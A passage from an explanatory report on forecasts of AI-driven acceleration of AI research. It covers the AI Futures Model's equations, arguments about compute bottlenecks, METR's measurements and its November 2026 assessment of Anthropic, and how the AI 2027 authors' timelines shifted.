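This calculation treats the tasks as strict complements, meaning that more of one can't make up for a shortage of another. Real research may be more flexible, since a team with unlimited code could try twenty versions of an idea instead of thinking hard about which one to try. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that Anthropic's figures rule out the strict case. If coding was half the work and each project needed a fixed amount of code, instant coding could at most double the amount of code written, but Anthropic reported an eightfold increase. The argument holds only if the new lines are about as useful as the old ones, and Kwa thinks they may well be wordier or less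 valuable.

Research also needs computing power for experiments, so a labour uplift (how many times more productive AI makes the researchers) is different from a pace multiplier. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety organisation. If compute stays the same, it becomes

pace multiplier = (labour uplift)<sup>0.55</sup>

A labour uplift of 1.7 speeds up research by a factor of only 1.34. A company needs a labour uplift of about 2.6 to get a pace multiplier of 1.7, and 3.5 to get a pace multiplier of 2. A company that reports a pace multiplier of 1.7 is therefore making a much larger claim than one that reports a labour uplift of 1.7.

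The exponent is a rough guess. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt estimates that a fourfold labour uplift would make AI progress 1.75 times as fast. By that conversion, a pace multiplier of 1.7 would require a labour uplift of about 3.7. Part of the difference may be that "AI progress" includes gains from larger training runs, which extra labour doesn't speed up.

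### The AI Futures Model, step by step

The AI Futures Model of December 2025 calculates the speed-up from its causes, whereas the April model interpolated between guesses. The December model uses the same equations for the whole period from the present day to superintelligence.

**Coding labour.** The model divides coding into tasks that require different levels of effective compute to automate. The share that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve, which by default levels off at 105% so that AI eventually does everything. Humans move to the tasks that remain. The tasks are strong but not strict complements, so making half of them instant multiplies coding labour by 2.8, compared with 2 for strict complements. The model then takes roughly the square root of the total, because adding coders helps less than speeding up one coder by the same factor. A hundred coders working side by side count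 as one coder working about ten times as fast.

**Experiment compute.** Coding labour and chips together determine how many experiments the company gets through:

X = [αC<sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − α)L<sup>ρ</sup>]<sup>1/ρ</sup>

Here *L* is the square root of coding labour, and *C* is experiment compute raised to the power 0.65, since extra chips also bring diminishing returns. The median *ρ* is about −0.155, which makes labour and compute slight complements. The table illustrates the formula with both inputs starting at 1 and *α* set to 0.63.

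| Change | Experiments, relative to the start |
|---|---|
| 10 times as many coders | 1.5 |
| 100 times as many coders | 2.1 |
| Unlimited coders | about 20 |
| 10 times as much compute | 2.5 |

The third row is the most uncertain. The modellers' 90% interval for research speed with unlimited coding labour is 2 to 201 times the starting speed.

**Research taste**, *T*, multiplies the value of each experiment. The median researcher at a leading company has a taste of 1, and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7. AI's taste improves with effective compute, and AI replaces the researchers it surpasses. Average taste therefore rises slowly while AI replaces only the weakest researchers, then much faster once everyone relies on AI's judgement. Beyond the human range, the model extends the same curve towards a distant limit. An AI three times as far above the median as the 99.9th-percentile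 researcher would get about 50 times as much from each experiment as the median researcher. There is no evidence yet on whether taste follows this curve so far beyond the human range.

**Software progress.** Taste multiplied by experiments gives research effort, which improves software efficiency, *S*:

dS/dt = S<sup>1 − β</sup> × T × X

The exponent *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each time software efficiency doubles, research effort must grow by a factor of 2<sup>β</sup> to keep efficiency growing at the same percentage rate.

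**Effective compute.** Effective compute is *S* multiplied by training compute. It determines how much coding AI can do and how good its taste is, which in turn affect how fast *S* grows.

The Automated Coder milestone is reached when coding is fully automated. The superhuman AI researcher milestone is reached when AI's research taste matches that of the best human researcher, and higher milestones require further gains. The model converts research ability into general ability only very roughly, so its dates for Top-Expert-Dominating AI are less reliable than those for the Automated Coder.

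The December version of the model used METR's time horizons to set the effective compute that an Automated Coder requires, so it remained sensitive to the doubling time and the required horizon, as the April model had been. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), also by Kwa, points out that the assumption about whether doublings get easier could by itself move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The rate at which research taste improves with effective compute is the most important input to the forecast from the Automated Coder to superintelligence.

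With Lifland's inputs, the new model dated the superhuman coder about five years later than the April model's time-horizon method did. He and his colleagues attribute two of those years to the new model's lower estimate of how much AI would help along the way, partly because the old model had neglected diminishing returns, and another year to the inclusion of experiment compute. More careful modelling of the feedback loop therefore accounts for more than half of the change in the forecast.

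### Coding uplift and revenue

In August 2026, the team reduced its reliance on time horizons, partly because the required horizon was so uncertain. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a leading company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assume that the excess over 1 grows exponentially. If the uplift is *u* today, the excess doubles every *d* months and an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of *U*, the wait is

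d × log<sub>2</sub>[(U − 1)/(u − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median inputs are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and a requirement of 20. That makes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, which leads to May 2028.

The requirement matters much less here than it did with time horizons, since raising it from 20 to 40 adds only about five months. The weak point is the estimate of today's uplift. Kokotajlo considers 1.04 "something like a lower bound", and starting from that value would delay the Automated Coder by almost two years. The full model adds some acceleration near the end, because its automation curve lets AI take over the last coding tasks completely.

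The other new anchor is the leading AI company's revenue, which has so far grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The forecasters extend that relationship and guess how much a company would earn when it first had an Automated Coder. Because they tie revenue to capability instead of to the calendar, a slowdown in datacentre construction or a speed-up in research still changes the forecast date. But revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company reserves for customers. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year, but the forecasters expect growth to slow, so their median inputs for current growth are five- to sevenfold a year.

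Each forecaster then combines the three methods using their own weights. The team found it somewhat encouraging that the methods gave similar dates, but this is weak evidence because the same people guessed the inputs to all three. The team concedes that its members may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Lifland had also seen the simple uplift model's results before he chose his uplift inputs.

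The August version also simulates the training of new models. A company can't benefit fully from a better algorithm until it has trained a model with that algorithm, so very fast takeoffs are less likely in this version.

### When acceleration sustains itself

In all these models, AI speeds up research. They differ on whether research would keep accelerating if the supply of chips and people stopped growing. It would do so only if better AI increased research effort faster than new ideas became harder to find.

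Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by Davidson and Tom Houlden, expresses the condition as a single number, *r*, the returns to software research. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below. *r* is lower if the easy improvements run out quickly or if researchers working in parallel get in each other's way. Even with a high *r*, progress slows as software approaches the limits of what the hardware can do.

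The AI Futures Model's version asks what would happen if only research taste improved. Suppose taste grows as S<sup>m</sup>. With coding and chips held constant, the equation for software progress then gives a growth rate proportional to S<sup>m − β</sup>, which rises only if *m* is greater than *β*. Each doubling of research speed takes

b = 2<sup>β/m − 1</sup>

times as long as the one before. With Lifland's inputs, the median *b* is 1.2, so each doubling takes 20% longer and taste alone can't sustain an explosion. This corresponds to a *β* about a quarter larger than *m*. To get AI 2027's figure of 0.7, *β* would have to be only about half of *m*.

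Doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations, and only 17% are at least as aggressive as AI 2027. The latter share rises to 35% among simulations that produce a superhuman coder in 2027. The same assumptions tend to produce both an early start and a fast takeoff, so the scenario's two boldest claims are more plausible together than if they were independent.

According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), acceleration sustains itself if the product of three factors exceeds 1: the return to research effort, the extra research effort that more capable AI provides, and the extra capability that better algorithms provide. AI companies could measure these factors.

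They estimate the first factor at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate the third at about 4.5 ECI points per doubling of algorithmic efficiency. The product then exceeds 1 if each ECI point raises research productivity by at least 15%.

To see how close this is, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff had reported a fourfold productivity gain from AI. If AI gave them no help at the start of that period, productivity rose by about 9% per point. Reaching 15% per point would have required a roughly tenfold gain. They conclude that the loops are "not currently strong enough" but appear to be strengthening, since recent models have added much more to research than early ones did.

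Their 9% is probably too high, because they think the staff overestimated the gain and because a labour uplift increases total research effort by a smaller amount. The 15% threshold is also uncertain. They cite a newer estimate, by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year across the whole process of building a model. If that is right and research inputs still only triple, the threshold drops to about 7%. A fourfold gain, if real, would exceed that, but a twofold gain, at about 4% per point, would not. Research inputs may also be growing faster now, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The calculation makes a self-sustaining acceleration before mid-2026 look unlikely, but it can't show how far away one is.

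### The case for bottlenecks

Critics doubt that automated AI researchers could achieve much without more chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to the final training runs of its products. If progress depends mainly on those experiments, a company that acquires a million automated researchers will still be limited by how many experiments its chips can run.

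Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume as an extreme case that experiment compute is the only input to algorithmic progress. In their model, automating every researcher would therefore not speed up that progress at all. They chose this assumption partly because it simplifies the mathematics, but they also consider it plausible. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used changes in the relative price of labour and compute to estimate how well one can replace the other, but their results were inconclusive, so the data can't yet rule the assumption out.

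Better algorithms may also need bigger training runs to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *T* is training compute. If *T* is 100, raising *A* from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising *A* further has no effect. An automated laboratory could then keep finding better algorithms but gain nothing from them until it had more chips.

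The limit on instant coding also applies to the software itself. If half the computation in running a system comes from a part that AI can improve and half from a part that it can't, even a perfect improvement only halves the total. Some parts also have little room left to improve. Code that already uses a chip at 50% efficiency can get at most twice as fast. AI could therefore cause a spurt of rapid progress that ends when most of the remaining computation comes from parts it can't improve.

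A sustained acceleration might also be limited to some kinds of work. Cunningham and colleagues think AI progress is more likely to accelerate first on work that a program can check. AI could become excellent at such work and still improve slowly at most other jobs, perhaps because it lacks the data to learn them. In that case, a superhuman coder could arrive in 2027 without AGI following soon after.

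### How the modellers reply

The AI Futures Project accepts much of this criticism. Its model includes experiment compute, complementary tasks and diminishing returns, and its median case has no explosion from taste alone. The model still allows a fast takeoff because better taste gets more out of each experiment, so progress can speed up even if the number of chips is fixed. Lifland adds that a company with vast amounts of AI labour could switch to research that needs fewer chips.

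Another reply challenges formulas that treat labour and compute as strong complements. In a world whose fastest chip performed one operation every ten seconds, researchers who fitted such a formula to their own mix of people and chips might conclude that even today's hardware could make AI progress only about four times as fast. That conclusion would be absurd, so a formula fitted to today's mix may be equally wrong about a world with vastly more labour. The objection still holds if experiments have to run one after another, because the time each one takes then limits progress, however many chips the company owns.

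The supply of chips isn't fixed either. Kwa calculates that tripling compute each year would increase research input about 1.6-fold a year, even without help from AI. AI might eventually speed up chip design and production too. Mainly for these reasons, Lifland put the probability of going from an Automated Coder to superintelligence within three years at 60%, higher than the model's 43%.

Kwa uses a simpler model to test how much the forecasts depend on optimistic assumptions. It has 8 parameters, while the AI Futures Model has 33. It applies Amdahl's law strictly, assumes AI never automates all of the research, and leaves out superhuman taste and superexponential horizons. Its median date for automating 99% of AI research is still 2032. The result depends mainly on how quickly ideas get harder to find and how much more capable AI must become to automate each further share of the work. The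 relative importance of labour and compute makes little difference, because both grow quickly.

Kwa's model is a good argument against the view that bottlenecks rule out transformative AI in the 2030s. It supports a 2027 date less strongly, because its result depends on several more years of growth in chips and algorithms.

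## Measuring how much AI already speeds up AI research

All of these forecasting models depend on an estimate of how much AI helps researchers today, and an error in that estimate can move the forecast by years. Researchers have timed people working with and without AI, asked them how much it helps, measured how much of the work it does, and checked whether new AI models improve faster than older ones did. The most detailed outside evidence so far is METR's eleven-week assessment of Anthropic, which combined several of these methods.

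### Timing people with and without AI

In METR's trial of early 2025, open-source developers could use AI only on a randomly chosen set of their tasks, so they couldn't save the easy ones for AI. According to Kwa, the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had slowed them down by about 20%. The slowdown is a poor guide to today's AI because the models were of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's generation. The misjudgement is still relevant because it means the developers overstated their own speed by a factor of nearly 1.5. Kwa thinks the misjudgement was partly due to inexperience with AI tools, which wouldn't apply to Anthropic's staff.

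METR started a new trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools, but METR (2026) reported in February that the results were unreliable. A growing number of developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. If AI doubled the speed of five developers and did nothing for five others, the average speed-up would be 1.5 times. If four of the first five stayed away, the average among the remaining six would be only about 1.17 times. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who signed up, and it doubted its time records for some developers. METR still thinks newer models probably speed developers up.

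### Self-reports and lines of code

METR (2026) also surveyed technical workers, 349 of them according to METR's *Featured Research*. The median respondent thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2 and their speed by 3. METR expects the increase in speed to overstate the increase in value. For example, if AI takes one hour to draw charts that would have taken a researcher ten hours, the task is done ten times as fast, but she might not have thought the charts were worth more than an hour of her time.

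Respondents estimated the gain in value as a factor of 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and expected 2.5 for March 2027. The March 2025 estimate covers roughly the period in which METR's trial measured a slowdown, though the people and the work were different. METR had doubts about the size of these estimates, and its own staff gave lower ones.

Anthropic's employees reported a fourfold productivity gain from Claude Mythos Preview. Greenblatt of Redwood Research pointed out that, if taken literally, this would mean Anthropic would be equally well off without AI if every technical employee did all their work, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. He considered this equivalence very unlikely. An engineer answering a quick question about productivity may well be thinking only of the time saved on code.

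Lines of code are easier to count, but their value is uncertain. Anthropic's code output was eight times as high in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. To convert this increase into a labour uplift, Kwa assumes that coding used to take half of a researcher's time and that AI hasn't sped up the other half. A standard economic formula raises each input, coding and other work, to the power of one half and multiplies the results, so the labour uplift is the square root of 8, or 2.8. The table shows the labour uplift from the same formula under more sceptical assumptions about the code, and the pace multiplier that each uplift gives with Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55.

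| Assumption about the new code | Real increase in code | Labour uplift | Pace multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| As concise and useful as the old code | 8 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 1.83 times as wordy | 4.4 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Wordy, and much of it barely useful | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The figure of 1.83 comes from ten developers in METR's 2025 trial and has an interval of 1.22 to 2.57. The last row follows a suggestion by Kwa's colleague Nate Rush, who thinks Kwa draws too much from a single metric. Kwa still thinks the labour uplift is probably over 2, partly because the calculation leaves out help with work other than coding.

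### The share of research that Claude leads

Anthropic also rates how much of its research and development Claude "leads", meaning Claude does the work under human supervision. In a September 2026 post, the company put the share at under 1% in February and 26% in August, and disclosed that it had used its own models to make the ratings. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces a critic's list of complaints about the company that includes the 26% figure.

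There is no reliable way to convert this share into a speed-up. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and had no effect on the rest, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. If Claude took as long as a person would to do that 26%, and people had no other use for the time it freed, research would go no faster. AI could also double the pace without leading any of the work, if it helped people do all of it faster.

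The share is more useful for judging how close Anthropic is to full automation. On his blog thezvi, Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and is plausibly close to full automation by the end of that year. Six months of data is very little to extrapolate from, especially since the tasks Claude takes over last may be much harder than the first 26%.

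### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A change in how fast a company's models improve is the most direct evidence of how much AI speeds up AI research, because it already includes the effect of bottlenecks. But the change alone isn't enough to identify its cause.

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their assessment on 5 November. According to the account Mowshowitz quotes, they saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on the efficiency of algorithms and training, computing power by area, headcounts, code output, spending on AI agents, and staff surveys. They interviewed about 15 key employees and met often with two researchers who METR believes know the most about the subject at Anthropic. Anthropic withheld some information it considered too sensitive. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group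 says* reports that METR takes no payment for its work, though AI companies give it free access to their models.

The main public calculation uses the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Unreleased models are important to this result. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz concedes that one could argue from the public models alone that Mythos was a single jump and that the rate of progress hadn't otherwise changed. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had reported an acceleration of 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto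 freno a la IA* (2026) explains.

METR's broader judgement is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. This range is wider than the interval around the AECI result, which is reasonable because METR also had to consider how well the index measures ability. Most METR staff on the project share the judgement, but there was disagreement within the team, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the assessment. METR considered a marked acceleration surprising in principle, because research has diminishing returns and depends on growing computing power, so some other input would have to increase a great deal.

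METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes most of the current acceleration to AI. Its estimate of AI's share is very uncertain; Infobae reports it as about 80%. That is a share of the increase in pace, not of the research itself. If the pace of progress rose from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the pace would have been 1.2 without that extra help, so AI multiplied it by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. The table repeats the calculation for the ends of METR's range.

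| Current pace (earlier pace = 1) | Pace without AI's extra help | Multiplier due to AI's extra help |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.06 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 2.1 |

Anthropic told METR that the gains come mainly from AI assisting people, with few fully autonomous contributions, although METR saw signs that autonomous contributions will soon matter more. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says that, in METR's view, AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

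The employees' own estimates were far higher. In informal Slack polls and interviews, users of the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into answering them and because individual gains don't add up to the same gain for the company. With Greenblatt's exponent, a twelvefold labour uplift would make progress almost four times as fast, about twice METR's estimate. A delay could explain some of the discrepancy, since help that researchers get in October can only improve models they finish later. But given the 2025 trial, the employees are probably also overestimating.

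METR found no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. METR isn't confident in this finding, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail. The finding counts against the view that a shortage of chips for experiments already cancels out AI's help. The finding is much weaker evidence about what would happen at a pace multiplier of 10 or 25, when experiments would have to keep up with far more AI labour.

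### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact anything in the assessment that wasn't already public, and it heavily redacted the roughly 100 pages METR submitted. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted material, which they do.

Outsiders can see the AECI result, but they can't check how METR arrived at AI's share of the acceleration or why it saw no serious bottlenecks. Forecasters need those parts most, because an acceleration caused by AI could reinforce itself, whereas one caused by hiring or a single better training method might not. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

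McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that the information is commercially sensitive and that publishing what drives the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the risk that worries METR. He accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check but thought Anthropic had made the right choice. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible and contrasts them with OpenAI's decision to publish its agents' success rates. McCandlish's argument is reasonable for details of training methods, but it less clearly justifies withholding AI's estimated contribution to each kind of work, which could be useful to the public without showing rivals how to copy anything.

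Mowshowitz infers that METR has a stronger case than it could publish. That may be true, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence can plausibly be read in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations are very unsure how to fit it together. The full report might therefore leave readers just as uncertain about how large the speedup is.

Later assessments may be easier to check. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes a separate arrangement, announced on 15 October, that gives six METR employees access similar to that of Anthropic's risk teams. The access doesn't cover the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings and can require only narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public. McCandlish also promised, "in the coming weeks", Anthropic's own analysis of how fast its AI is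 progressing and where the company stands under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities.

### Anthropic's August estimate

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it didn't yet believe AI had doubled its pace, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The company still rated the risk from automated research as "low". rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says the company was less confident in that rating than before, because its models had saturated its best task-based tests.

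METR also published its review of that part of the report on 5 November, according to its list of publications. After reading both the public and the private version, METR concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in KSL). It could not give more precise figures because of the redactions. In May, METR (2026) had been harsher about the corresponding section of Anthropic's February report, whose conclusion it found inadequately supported. It criticised the sample size and wording of a staff survey, and the report's failure to consider that research might accelerate substantially before AI automates all of it.

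Anthropic's "less than twice" in August and METR's "about twice" conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic compared the pace of its research with what it would be without AI. METR compared Anthropic's present progress with its past progress, whatever the cause of the change, and had data from models that finished training after the August report. On METR's central estimates, the extra help from AI since October 2025 multiplies the pace by about 1.7, still below 2.

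However, researchers were already using AI before October 2025. If AI made progress 1.1 times as fast in that earlier period, the total speedup is now about 1.83 times. If the earlier figure was 1.2, the total is 2. Whether AI has doubled Anthropic's pace therefore depends on a small earlier speedup that nobody measured well at the time. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold that its own policy sets for "dramatic acceleration".

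### Other explanations for the acceleration

The acceleration might be partly an effect of the index. AP reports METR's caution that it may not extend beyond well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade, to messier work. A company that trains its models harder on checkable tasks will raise its AECI score faster than the models' general ability. Epoch AI also found that the result depended on the measure when it studied an earlier acceleration, around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Reasoning models improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models on three measures, but a fourth, an index built from a machine-learning benchmark called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. METR notes that the AECI can also understate progress, since it has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world impact.

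Epoch's finding also illustrates how progress can speed up without much help from AI. New training methods and more computation per answer arrived in the same few months as the reasoning models, so Epoch could not separate their effects. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large role in Anthropic's own acceleration in late 2025, and that AI became the main cause later, but outsiders can't check the evidence for that change.

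Higher spending may also explain the acceleration. Naam reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of it to faster growth in spending and other inputs, while leaving open how much came from AI. Anthropic had more to spend. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written in spring 2026, Todd (2026) put OpenAI's revenue growth at three- to fourfold a year, compared with tenfold for Anthropic. He also considered whether an unusually large increase in training compute could explain why that spring's models were so strong. METR has since ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but higher spending on staff, data and experiments could still have contributed.

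The two explanations partly overlap, because much of the extra money can be spent on running AI agents. An economist may count that spending as a larger input, while METR may count the resulting progress as due to AI, and both would be right. A forecast depends on whether the spending can keep growing and whether each dollar buys more research as the agents improve. If only the spending grows, the acceleration ends when the money runs short.

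Naam's main explanation is that Anthropic was catching up with its rivals. A company that is catching up can improve faster than before even if the industry's pace doesn't change. Suppose the best models gain 15 index points a year. A company starts level with them, falls 5 points behind over 18 months, then draws level again in the next 12. Its rate rises from 11.7 points a year to 20, a 1.7-fold acceleration, while the best models improve at the same rate throughout.

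Anthropic's history fits this example fairly well. Epoch AI lists versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the best non-reasoning models in June and October 2024, early in METR's baseline period. If Anthropic then lost ground as rivals moved to reasoning models, its baseline growth rate would be unusually low. METR lists a low early growth rate as a reason it may have overestimated the acceleration. The public frontier has also sped up very little. Epoch puts its growth at about 14 points a year since September 2024, and the gain from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra works out at about 16.

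Public releases are an imperfect test, because METR's result depends partly on unreleased Anthropic models, and Anthropic's rivals have unreleased models too. Catching up can't explain a company's growth once it has taken the lead. If catching up was the main cause of Anthropic's faster growth, that growth should soon fall back towards 14 to 16 points a year. If AI was the main cause, growth should stay near the new rate or rise further, and the public frontier should also start to speed up once the companies release these models.

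## How the scenario's authors returned to 2027 in November 2026

Five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, AI 2027 returned its forecast to 2027. The forecast dates had moved later during 2025, mainly because of corrections to the forecasting models, and earlier during 2026, mainly because AI improved faster than expected.

### The medians from April 2025 to August 2026

The authors have used several milestones, and a switch from one to another can look like a change of mind, so the table shows which milestone each median refers to.

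| When | Who | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion | 2028 |
| April 2025 | Lifland | Superhuman coder | 2030 |
| April 2025 | Lifland | TED-AI | 2031 |
| July 2025 | Lifland | TED-AI | 2033 |
| November 2025 | Lifland | TED-AI | 2035 |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Late 2029 |
| December 2025 | Lifland | Automated Coder | Mid-2032 |
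| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 |
| April 2026 | Lifland | Automated Coder | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | November 2027 |
| August 2026 | Brendan Halstead | Automated Coder | January 2029 |
| August 2026 | Lifland | Automated Coder | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 |
| August 2026 | Lifland | Superhuman AI researcher | About 2030 |
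| November 2026 | All the authors | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

Lifland explained how his forecasts changed during 2025 in a January 2026 post, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. In April 2025 the two versions of the timelines model gave 2027 and 2028 for the superhuman coder. He chose 2030 because he thought the model might be flawed or lack important factors, and he added a year to get 2031 for TED-AI. In July he moved TED-AI to 2033, after the corrections to the model and the METR trial in which AI slowed developers down. Early results from the AI Futures Model led him to move it to 2035 in November.

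The finished model of December 2025 put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one had. According to the AI Futures Project, this change in the modelling affected the authors' views more than any new evidence about AI did. With Lifland's inputs, the model gave a date of late 2030 for an Automated Coder. He moved his own median to mid-2032 to allow for undiscovered mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. (The April 2026 update gives his starting point as early 2032.) Kokotajlo mostly accepted the model's date over his own intuition, which was still that an Automated Coder was no more than five years away.

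Press reports then said that Kokotajlo had moved AGI from 2027 to 2034. The January post corrected such coverage, and according to a summary on Longterm Wiki, its main point was that the authors had never been confident of AGI in 2027. Neither year matches Kokotajlo's medians, though the reports would have been nearly right about Lifland. Kokotajlo's median in April 2025 was 2028, and 2027 was only his most likely year. A reader of the August 2026 update calculated that his median for TED-AI was less than two and a half years away, which puts it before early 2029. He had brought that date forward by about a year and a half in April 2026 and presumably by some months more over the summer, so in December 2025 it was probably 2030 or early 2031.

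In April 2026 both forecasters moved their dates for the Automated Coder about a year and a half earlier. Their reasons included shorter doubling times, Kokotajlo's lower required horizon, METR's new set of tasks, and results for three recent models. Beyond the benchmarks, the AI Futures Project cites the revenue of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, which had reached an annualised rate of over $2.5 billion nine months after its release. It also says that some company researchers whom the team respects were giving the same early dates in private as in public.

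The team had also begun to use the scenario as a forecasting tool. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that the scenario's measurable quantities were advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they later raised the figure to 75%. At 75%, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. Kokotajlo took one month off his August forecast for this reason, and otherwise used the model's date. Halstead, who published his own forecast for the first time, thought the model was too confident. He gave a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, compared with the model's 70%.

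In December 2025, Lifland's 80% interval ran from mid-2027 to 2085. By August 2026, it ran from June 2027 to October 2070. His median had moved by two and a half years, but the early end of his range had hardly changed, so he had considered arrival in 2027 about equally likely throughout.

In their August forecasts, Lifland and colleagues also stated more clearly that their dates assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. They had implied in earlier documents that the dates allowed for government slowdowns, although some of the authors had assumed there would be none. This change may therefore account for part of the move towards earlier dates.

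### From METR's estimate to a pace of 1.7

METR's central estimates were that the pace had doubled and that AI accounted for 80% of the increase. Without AI, the pace would have risen only 1.2-fold, so AI's multiplier is 2/1.2, or 1.67. Splitting the increase on a logarithmic scale gives 2<sup>0.8</sup>, or 1.74. Both round to 1.7, the multiplier that Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) attribute to AI in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

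They put this five months ahead of AI 2027. The scenario's multipliers apply only to algorithmic progress, so an overall pace of 1.7 corresponds to a multiplier of 2.4. The scenario's multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027, when Agent-2 arrives. If it stays at 1.5 until January, METR's October estimate is about three months early. If it rises steadily between the two dates, Anthropic is roughly on schedule.

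A five-month lead therefore needs a further assumption, such as a delay between research and results. METR measured finished models, and the research that Agent-2 speeds up in January would improve finished models only some months later.

Any lead is surprising, because the team's grading had put AI's help to researchers, or uplift, far behind the scenario. Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, noted that the grading put uplift at only 17% of what the scenario had predicted, and that the 65% figure came mostly from benchmark scores and datacentre construction. Uplift was still well behind the other measures in August. AI can't have gone from so far behind to five months ahead in a single quarter. Most of the change probably comes from replacing the team's guesses about uplift with Anthropic's internal data, to which METR had access.

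In August, even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would multiply the pace by 1.7 or more in November 2026. A rough calculation with his median inputs shows why. His trend for coding uplift reaches about 2.5 by November. If coding is half of a researcher's work, that gives a labour uplift of 1.6, which with Greenblatt's exponent multiplies the pace by only 1.3. Multiplying it by 1.7 would require a coding uplift of nearly 7, which Kokotajlo's trend reaches in about September 2027. Greenblatt had also predicted a small speed-up for the year, of 1.15 to 1.3, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

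### Six routes to a date

The November update is mainly about the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which Lifland and colleagues now describe as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They estimate its arrival by several methods:

| Method | What it extends | SAR date |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | Anthropic's recent pace of progress | July or September 2027 |
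| Labour uplift | Productivity that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per index point | How much more each point adds than before | July or December 2027 |
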